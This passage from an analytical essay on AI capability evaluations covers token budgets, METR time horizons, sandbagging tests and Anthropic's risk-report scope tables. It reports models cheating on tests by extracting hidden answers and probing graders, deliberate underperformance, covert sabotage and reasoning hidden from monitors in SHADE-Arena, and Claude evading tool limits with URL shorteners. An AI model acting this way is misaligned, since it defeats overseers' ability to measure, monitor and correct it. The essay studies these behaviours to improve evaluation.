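|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
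| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The HealthBench row shows that one kind of extra effort can be useless while another still helps. A tester who raised only the token budget would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

Repeated submissions count as a success if any one is correct. That suits hacking better than medical advice, because an attacker can see whether an exploit worked, while a patient may not know which of three answers to believe. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it was not.

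The clearest gains from larger budgets come from cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This makes small budgets especially misleading for inability claims, which are often about long tasks. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below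 30 million tokens.

Larger token budgets do not always help. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents that train other models. On the hardest benchmark, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents refined their original strategy but did not find a better one. How testers divide the budget also matters. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but past a certain point several separate sessions produced larger gains than one longer session. A flat curve for a single long run may therefore reflect how testers used the tokens.

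Fine-tuning on the task goes further than any of these methods because it changes the model. Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring out an ability the model already has, while a large training set can teach it a new one. Someone who can only type into a chat window cannot fine-tune the model, so an inability claim should say whether it covers people who can.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

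METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, not the time the model takes. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then uses a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold for the model, runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

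The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the result does not necessarily carry over to other kinds of work. When METR (2026) applied the method elsewhere, time horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen.

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would score its work. The estimate of Sol's ability depended on what METR did with such runs:

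| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a run in which Sol took the shortcut as a failure means assuming that Sol would not have solved the task honestly, although it may never have tried. Counting the run as a success means treating finding the answer key as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding these runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

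Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the standard estimate would place Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But that estimate, 11.3 hours, is not an upper bound on what Sol can do. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions might therefore have led Sol to make more honest attempts, some of which might have succeeded. In that sense, part of the uncertainty comes from incomplete elicitation.

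METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This argument is reasonable, but it fails if a model departs sharply from the trend and the other benchmarks don't detect the jump. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" beside METR's conclusion would misunderstand what supported it.

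### When a model outgrows the test

Even without the cheating, METR's tasks could not have reliably measured an ability as high as the larger estimates. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite of tasks it used for Sol. The 71-hour and 270-hour estimates are far above that limit. The 11.3-hour estimate is below it, but its confidence interval extends to 40 hours.

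The fitted curve is logistic, so if it uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by a fixed factor. Suppose a model solves 80% of 16-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the suite has almost no longer tasks. Its success rate would fall to 50% at 64 hours if each doubling halves the odds, but at 256 hours if each doubling divides them by only 1.41. Testers need longer tasks, including some that the model fails, to find out which factor is right.

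When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated. The score still supports the claim that the model can do those tasks, but it no longer supports any claim about what the model cannot do, because a slightly better model and a vastly better one would score almost the same. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's suite as nearly saturated by Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of about 12 hours had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would take on them. The estimate also depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR (2026) switched to a larger suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model had not changed.

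A computing budget can similarly limit a model's score. AISI estimated the length of cyber task at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI treats a score as a lower bound whenever performance is still rising at the end of the test. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and describe the remaining growth as weak if it is less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all ten models tested on AISI's set of short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

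Testers can restore some headroom by adding harder tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such failures can again support a claim that a model cannot do something, but only under the elicitation that METR used.

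New tests can quickly become too easy to measure a model's limits. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tried to measure what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra did so well on the benchmark's longer tasks that its time horizon could be estimated only roughly, at 8 minutes to an hour. A reliable estimate would require new, longer tasks.

### Testing the elicitation method

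A model's score can overstate its real ability at a task if it cheats, or understate it if it sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. The developer of a sandbagging model might wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability and give it fewer safeguards than it needs. Ordinary elicitation assumes that the model is trying, so more attempts or a larger budget may not help if it isn't.

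Researchers can test an elicitation method by hiding an ability that they know a model has. They train the model to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. The score with the password shows how much there was to recover. *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used this approach, training models to imitate a weaker model when the password was absent. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, largely recovered the hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models and found that fine-tuning was generally the most effective.

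Taylor and colleagues ran a harder test as a contest between two teams. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged by hiding abilities. The other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, changing prompts and examining the models' internal activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

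These results are poor for detecting sandbagging but more encouraging for inability claims. Testers can find out what a model can do by training it and using the higher score, whether or not its original low score was deliberate. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some benign models, which made sandbaggers harder to identify, but for an inability claim that improvement is useful information about what the model can do after a little training.

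The method depends on having a correct example of the same task. Training on other tasks did not reliably work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. Taylor and colleagues took their examples from a stronger model in place of human-written ones. Testers of the most capable model available have no stronger model to copy, and for some dangerous tasks nobody may be able to write a safe, correct demonstration. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. The study's tests had clear right answers, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model.

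Jang and colleagues trained models to follow deliberate strategies for underperforming, and some of these models resisted reinforcement learning while keeping their performance on other tasks. Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely, so it fails if the model avoids making any. Fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the hidden abilities, because it does not rely on the model to produce the examples. The result limits what the 2024 experiment can support, because a method that works on models imitating weaker ones may fail on models that follow a strategy. A developer who cites such a test as evidence of good elicitation should say how the testers hid the ability.

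Jang and colleagues found that some current models reasoned explicitly about holding back during training when they had enough information about how it worked, even though no one had trained them to reason this way. This does not mean they could hold back successfully against a developer's efforts, and in these experiments monitors could identify the models that had learned to underperform.

### The UK AI Security Institute's protocol

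AISI introduced its protocol, a checklist, in July 2025 to make elicitation experiments more consistent across its teams. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They keep the tasks used to develop a technique separate from those used to report its results, because a prompt tuned on the test questions could make the technique look more effective than it is. They also report techniques that failed, so that colleagues do not repeat them.

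The checklist also covers the skill of getting the best out of a model. Researchers find and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats some of this guidance as evolving norms because good elicitation is partly a craft.

Such a protocol mainhelps an inability claim by leaving a record, so researchers can report that the model failed with certain tools and prompts after they had fixed the obvious faults, rather than only that it failed. Someone may still find a better technique, and researchers cannot tell from a checklist of good practice when they have done enough. AISI has since started work on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

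### How much effort is enough

A common view is that testers should try as hard to elicit a capability as the people who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether their elicitation is "comprehensive enough to match the elicitation efforts of potential threat actors". One policy called for elicitation to reflect the resources available to such people. It scored 75% on this criterion, losing marks partly because it did not specify those resources. AISI's protocol also covers differences in malicious users' technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

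This standard keeps the claim specific enough to test and avoids restricting a model because of an attack that nobody could afford. It can also require more effort than evaluators usually make. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run on its cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Many amateurs could pay that, so a test limited to 2.5 million tokens would fall short of what they could do, let alone what a well-funded group could do.

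Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a small token budget, this figure is high because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly into runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point gives an estimate of what a successful attack would cost, which testers can compare with what a misuser could spend. They still have to allow for attackers who need only one success and are willing to pay more than this minimum.

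The case for a margin is that misusers will have better resources later. AISI expects that capabilities that are now too expensive will become more accessible as the cost per token falls. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. If the same relation continued and the price of tokens fell tenfold, a misuser could buy 500 million tokens for the current price of 50 million. That is about 3.3 more doublings, which would raise the success rate to about 48%. A developer who wants an inability claim to hold through such a price fall would need to test with ten times today's misuser budget.

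No similar calculation exists for better scaffolds or prompts. The new scaffold that let GPT-4 Turbo exploit far more software flaws did not follow from any price trend, so a margin for future inventions is partly a guess. If the margin is too small, a dangerous ability could go undiscovered, but an overly large one could make developers restrict useful models without good reason. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, needs a larger margin than one who can restrict access later, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

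Matching the effort of misusers also leaves out the risk from a misaligned model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart argued that human effort may be a poor guide to this risk. A margin helps here only if testers can recover abilities that the model hides or that testers do not know how to use.

METR has relied on a safety margin when a model was well below the level of concern. After evaluating GPT-5, it judged that "further incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or models copying themselves and escaping control. METR could rely partly on that finding when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and saw no risky changes in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools. The whole range was within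 what its tasks could measure. For Sol, seven months later, METR's standard estimate had an upper limit of 40 hours, and METR could not reliably measure the remaining margin with its tasks.

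## Model versions, fine-tuning and scale

Evaluators and developers often extend a result from one model to another, as METR did from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because nobody repeats every test on every version. The model people use may have had a few more days of training than the tested one or an extra round of fine-tuning, or it may differ in size or generation.

Inability claims carry over to other models more easily than alignment claims. If a strong model fails at a task despite thorough elicitation, a weaker model will probably fail too. Anthropic's February 2026 claim about automated research has this form. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes it as covering Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", although METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the claim. "Less capable" has to mean less capable at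 the specific task, since a model with a lower average score may still be better at that task.

A weaker model may misbehave more or less often than a stronger one, depending on how its developer trained it, so an alignment claim about one may not hold for the other.

### Size and generation

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They attacked the models with 56 jailbreak techniques and with text that imitates a model's own reasoning, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers. Training methods and reasoning ability mattered more for safety than size. GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model, ahead of the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

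Newer models were not reliably safer either. A Mistral model from December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than one from 2023, but three models from the second half of 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024. These comparisons refute any general rule that a larger or newer model is at least as safe as a smaller or older one, but they do not isolate the effect of size or age, because the families also differ in training data and architecture.

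An overall score can hide a decline in one area. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 models. GPT-5 ranked first overall and scored 3.8 points higher than its predecessor, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower. Privacy also fell between generations in most of the model families tested. The models were tested as providers deploy them, with content filters on, so changes to the filters may account for some of the differences. A hospital choosing a model for patient records would want to know about the drop in privacy whatever caused it.

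Even a single ability can move in both directions between generations. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model performs an ordinary task while trying to complete a harmful side task in secret. It succeeds if it completes the side task and a monitoring model rates its suspiciousness below 30 out of 100. Anthropic (2025) reported these success rates for Claude Opus 4 and its predecessor:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
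|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the model's extended thinking | 11% | 0% |
| Model has a hidden place to think | 16% | 26% |
| Model has neither | 11% | 17% |

Opus 4 was better at sabotage in two of the conditions. It never succeeded in the other because it kept mentioning the side task in its thinking, despite instructions not to. Anthropic used this weakness as evidence that Opus 4 could not reliably hide a complex plan, but later models did not all share it to the same degree. In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says this 2026 model seems more reliable than earlier ones at keeping its reasoning hidden.

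### Fine-tuned copies and checkpoints

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can change safety behaviour a great deal. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled versions of other companies' open models were consistently less safe than the originals. Deniz and colleagues compared models with the same base architecture on language tasks reworded to cause mistakes. Robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100 with a form of distillation that omits a correction step on the model's own outputs. Such tasks typically have only two or three possible answers, so guessing would score far higher than 2.6, and some of the drop may come from answers in an unusable form. A distilled model can keep much of its apparent capability, so a developer who checked only ordinary benchmarks could miss the change.

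Lighter fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Gov, a copy of Sonnet 4.5 with light further training to make it refuse less in classified government work. Anthropic expected much of the evidence about Sonnet 4.5, including its abilities and its behaviour in training, to apply to Claude Gov, so it repeated only an automated behavioural audit. Claude Gov cooperated with apparent misuse significantly more often than the original, in some cases accepting requests that Anthropic had not wanted it to accept. Measures of deception and sabotage changed little or not at all. Repeating the audit took little effort, and it exposed a side effect that Anthropic could not have found in the original model's results.

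Anthropic also assessed a copy that refuses less often, which it uses to test dangerous abilities. This copy was significantly more willing to go along with prompts saying it had already smuggled out its own weights. Its scores for deception and self-preservation rose modestly but stayed within the range of recent models. Anthropic's introduction calls the copy a version of Opus 4.5, but the heading calls it a version of Opus 4.6, so it is unclear which model the results describe.

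Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behavior only in certain contexts. In an experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, researchers trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any available means. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, the blogger thezvi explains that the model exploited flaws in scoring more often when a task involved a reward or a grader. Without such cues, it still looked fairly well aligned. It also cheated significantly less when the researchers described one task as an evaluation of reward hacking, though the same description had hardly affected the snapshot before this training. Results from the original snapshot would therefore be misleading about the fine-tuned model in some contexts and roughly right in others.

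Checkpoints from one training run can differ in alignment as well. Anthropic reports that Opus 4's alignment was still improving rapidly when its training ended. Tests on an earlier checkpoint would therefore have understated the final model's alignment, and in another run they could overstate it. Anthropic now conducts a review before using a new model widely inside the company, but according to thezvi, the evidence for that review comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints.

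### The scope table in Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk is its most detailed attempt to state which other models a claim covers. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Opus 4. It argued that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, bad at hiding its reasoning and unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, and that monitoring and security would limit what it could do.

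Anthropic wrote that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so the argument "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models". It listed thirteen claims that the argument depends on, with examples of circumstances that would call each into doubt. These are expiry conditions, meaning named events after which a claim no longer counts as supported until someone re-examines it. The last column below adds a judgement about whether someone outside Anthropic could tell that the circumstance had arisen.

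| Claim | Circumstance that would undermine it | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely deployed model for misalignment | It deploys a newly fine-tuned model for broad use, including internal use | Public releases only |
| Anthropic knows of no further coherent misaligned goals that would raise the risk | A new audit reports concerning findings | If Anthropic publishes them |
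| The audit can find dangerous goals in models up to Opus 4's level | A deliberately misaligned model evades every audit method, or an audited model attempts something egregious | Partly, through research and public incidents |
| Tests of deception and related abilities are good enough | A new method gives less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test | Partly, with access to the model and test |
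| The model has no new abilities that undermine the audit | Reasoning improves by three months of early-2025 progress, or far more of it happens outside readable text | Roughly, from benchmarks |
| The model is not much weaker than its training would predict | Ability on risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning, then declines without explanation | No |
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility in a risky setting | No |
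| Humans take part in all critical safety and security research | Models do nearly all the work of one such function without adequate expert review | No |
| Security makes backdoors hard to insert and use | A similarly capable model inserts an effective one | After disclosure |
| Security makes model weights hard to steal | A similarly capable model gets them out | After disclosure |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports that a government using Claude relies on any language model in this way | Partly, through journalism |
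| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic cannot stop or mitigate it | Partly, through journalism |
| Progress is gradual | A model has five times the reinforcement learning episodes of the last covered model, or equivalent gains from pretraining | No |

A failed condition does not always require a new report. For a newly fine-tuned model, Anthropic suggests that rerunning part of the audit may be enough. It expects a full revision if reasoning improves by much more than three months' worth of progress, and usually if a new mechanism moves reasoning out of readable text.

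### The numerical triggers

Under the first row's exemption for patches, Anthropic need not repeat the audit if a fine-tuning run uses less than 5% of the compute used to fine-tune an already evaluated model and Anthropic does not expect the run to change the model's alignment. The second condition matters more, because compute is a weak guide to how much behaviour will change. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, a small set of well-chosen examples worked as well as a far larger one. A small patch with the wrong data could similarly do a lot of harm.

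The two limits on progress use different starting points. Anthropic measures the three months of reasoning progress from Opus 4, so small gains in successive models add up. It measures the fivefold increase in training from the previous covered model, so the baseline moves with each one. Three successors, each with four times the reinforcement learning episodes of the last, would all pass the fivefold limit even though the third had 64 times as many as Opus 4. The limit on reasoning and the requirement for a new audit would probably catch such a model.

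Anthropic does not say how to measure three months of early-2025 progress. A developer could use an index that combines many benchmarks, but the result might depend on which index it chose. The unit has the advantage of staying fixed if progress speeds up, because it refers to the pace of early 2025. A model that improved that much in three weeks would therefore still reach the limit.

Success rates on sabotage tests could rise substantially without triggering a review of the claim. Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of SHADE-Arena attempts when it had a hidden place to think. If everything other than an undetected success counts as a failure, its failure rate was 74%. A new method would have to more than halve that rate, to below 37%, and so raise the success rate above 63%, to meet the condition. If a method doubled the success rate to 52%, the claim would still formally stand. However, Anthropic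 presents its triggers as examples and could treat a smaller gain as a reason to review the claim.

The figure of 25 staff is a proxy for informal monitoring. Anthropic expected to catch much misbehaviour because its employees use the models all day and report anything strange. Someone is more likely to notice misbehaviour when more people can see what a model is doing, but this also depends on whether they read its work closely or approve it automatically. Anthropic acknowledges that most users of its coding tool let it change code without approval.

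### One model in, two out

Anthropic then went through the thirteen claims for Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4. It had run a lighter audit with its automated auditor, its published tests of misaligned behaviour and SHADE-Arena, and found no major new concerns. It judged that the model's abilities had improved moderately, as expected, and that its extended thinking worked in much the same way as Opus 4's. It concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1.

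For six of the thirteen claims, Anthropic's entire reasoning is that the release of Opus 4.1 does not change them. This reasoning is enough for the claims about governments and other AI developers, because a modest update hardly affects who uses Claude. It is weaker for the two security claims, because unchanged security can become easier to defeat if the model improves. Those two claims therefore also depend on the finding that the improvement was moderate, and Anthropic withheld some of the details behind that finding.

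Anthropic left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, citing Sonnet's additional abilities and both models' greater evaluation awareness. It wrote that covering them would take at least minor revisions, but gave no row-by-row analysis. Evaluation awareness also has no row of its own, though it bears on whether the audit can find dangerous goals.

The exclusion of Haiku 4.5, a small model, shows that size alone is not enough to define the argument's domain of validity. Both models were excluded because their greater tendency to recognise tests weakened the evidence that the argument used. Exclusion does not mean that a model is more dangerous. Anthropic describes both models as progress towards heavier use of alignment training, which it expected to make models safer.

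All three models came out before Anthropic finalised the report in late October, so this did not test whether conditions set in advance would constrain a later release. Anthropic expected time and new research to make future applications harder.

### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can estimate only one of the four main numerical triggers, the three months of progress. They don't know the compute used for a patch, the number of reinforcement learning episodes or how many employees can see a model's work. In the public version of its report, Anthropic removed its rough estimate of the growth in compute between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, although METR, which reviewed the report, received the full text.

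The conditions that outsiders can investigate mostly concern research and use. An academic group could train a misaligned model and try to get it past published audit methods, but would need Anthropic's cooperation to test it against the full set. A journalist could learn that a ministry relies on a chatbot for important decisions. Neither could find out that a model's abilities had declined during fine-tuning, which Anthropic lists as a possible sign of sandbagging. The table is therefore most useful to people inside the company and reviewers with similar access. Outsiders can still use it to ask whether a particular condition has failed, which is easier to answer than a general question about safety.

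### From a table to a coverage date

The table still appears, now with thirteen rows, in two Anthropic reports from 2026, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company-wide risk report of February. A new row covers the safeguards around the model and lists a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena as a clear reason for concern. The row on other AI developers is gone. Anthropic by then expected some of them to make substantial use of Opus 4.6, so it may no longer have been able to make that row's claim.

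Smaller edits changed the conditions in both directions:

- The patch exemption now requires good reason to expect no substantial change in behaviour, where the pilot had required only that Anthropic did not expect one.
- The security rows now also cover newly discovered weaknesses in Anthropic's own controls.
- Before an assessment is complete, small-scale use that affects the real world needs "meaningful oversight or monitoring". The pilot had specified hands-on human oversight.
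- An updated audit now has to report major new concerns, and not just new ones, to undermine the claim about misaligned goals.
- The row on governments applies when Anthropic gains credible evidence of heavy reliance. In the pilot, credible reports were enough, which made the condition easier for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6 drew on wide use of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, without warning signs of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic cautions that this cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe. The argument requires experience with a model that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable. Even then, someone could poison the training data and change a model's alignment without changing its abilities or the usual training methods.

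The company-wide report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic puts the report's table in the section on sabotage and adds a simpler rule for existing models. Anthropic judges that nearly all of these models, which an appendix lists, pose no more risk than Opus 4.6 because they have similar audit results and uses, are much less capable, or have far fewer opportunities to cause harm. The first reason relies on alignment evidence about each model, but the second applies even to a misaligned model if it is too weak to do serious damage.

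A separate rule in Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted by gentic.news, applies when the company publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its latest risk report. Anthropic must then publish a discussion of how the new model affects the risk analysis. The rule soon led to a dispute over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and described as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. Critics alleged that Anthropic had not published the required discussion. Whether it had broken the rule depended partly on whether the release counted as public deployment. Anthropic's risk update for the model does analyse misalignment, including how it might undermine safety research. When a rule doesn't define words such as "significantly" or "publicly", people who know the facts can still disagree about whether it was followed.

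Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report's misalignment argument applies only to present models, thezvi notes, but these include Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. In the same report, Anthropic raised a February risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of a fault in the deployment context.

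A coverage date is easy to apply. Readers know that an incident on 20 July was not part of the evidence and that a model from August needs a separate argument. The date also shows how old the evidence is. In February, Anthropic planned to publish a risk report every three to six months. With a one-month delay between the coverage date and publication, the evidence could be seven months old by the time the next report appears.

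But readers can't tell from a date alone which changes would matter. A patch on 16 July might not affect the argument, while a change in monitoring on 14 July could already have invalidated it. The scope table gave reasons for each limit, so a reader could work out what evidence a new model would need. The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites the August report in explaining its risk rating, but Anthropic also mentions that METR's external testing of the new models was consistent with its assessment. The new tests are essential because the date and model list in the August report don't cover these models. The best statement would give the date, the exact models and the conditions for extending the claim.

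### Alert thresholds and reference models

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows for progress in capabilities between tests. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards, but its regular tests use a lower alert threshold. A model that scores above this threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cyber capability but not the critical level.

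Suppose the critical level corresponds to a test score of 80%, models are tested every three months, and scores rise by 5 points a month. The threshold can then be no higher than 65%. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, a model just below the threshold could reach the critical level in six weeks, halfway to the next test. The framework lets Google DeepMind test more often or move the threshold when progress speeds up. In the first version, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These figures are close to those in Anthropic's table.

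The margin between a model's score and the threshold makes a claim about that model useful for its near successors. Outsiders can check the margin if they know the score, the threshold and the date of the next test. It suits claims that a model can't do something, because the relevant scores usually rise gradually. It would work less well for alignment, because a single fine-tuning run can change how a model behaves without producing intermediate scores that give warning.

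The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer skip some requirements, including independent external evaluation, for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and must score no higher than the assessed model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences. It must also have no known differences in design, abilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

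The reference model must generally have gone through the full risk assessment, so a developer cannot use a chain of slightly different models, each justified only by the one before it. This requirement avoids the moving baseline in Anthropic's fivefold rule. Outsiders could also often check the benchmark condition themselves.

The weakness is the word "known". Lower benchmark scores support the claim that a new model can do no more than the reference model, but they are weak evidence of how it tends to behave. A small model with greater evaluation awareness, like Haiku 4.5, might pass every benchmark condition, and the developer would know to exclude it only if someone had run the alignment tests that reveal the difference. Anthropic's table handles this better because it requires at least a partial new audit for almost every widely deployed model, even one no more capable than its predecessor.

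## The system and setting around the model

A developer can leave a model unchanged and still make it more or less safe by changing the system around it. A chat assistant that misunderstands a request to tidy up a database gives the user bad advice, but the same model running as a coding agent with permission to edit the live database may delete customer records. If the model has a memory, a malicious instruction it reads on Monday can affect its work on Friday. A better scaffold can make the model far more capable, as GPT-4 Turbo's results on software flaws showed. A filter may block a harmful answer from the model. Staff may notice a mistake in time to undo it, or they may never check the model's work.

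Some misbehaviour is possible only with tools. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. The cases Anthropic had found so far had minimal real-world impact. Without web access, Claude could at most have suggested such actions, so good results in a plain chat test would have been weak evidence that it would not take them when given tools.

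### Anthropic's human feedback platforms

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic does this through human feedback platforms, which lacked one of its main safeguards for eleven months.

In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where people conversed with the models or rated their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and there were around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which quotes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, while the rest only rated a fixed set of answers.

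The cause was a marker attached to the traffic, a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations. Removing the filters may be reasonable for employees a company has vetted itself, but outside vendors had vetted these contractors. Anthropic writes that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even people seeking to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor as a red-teamer, attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

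After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have served harmful or harmless purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

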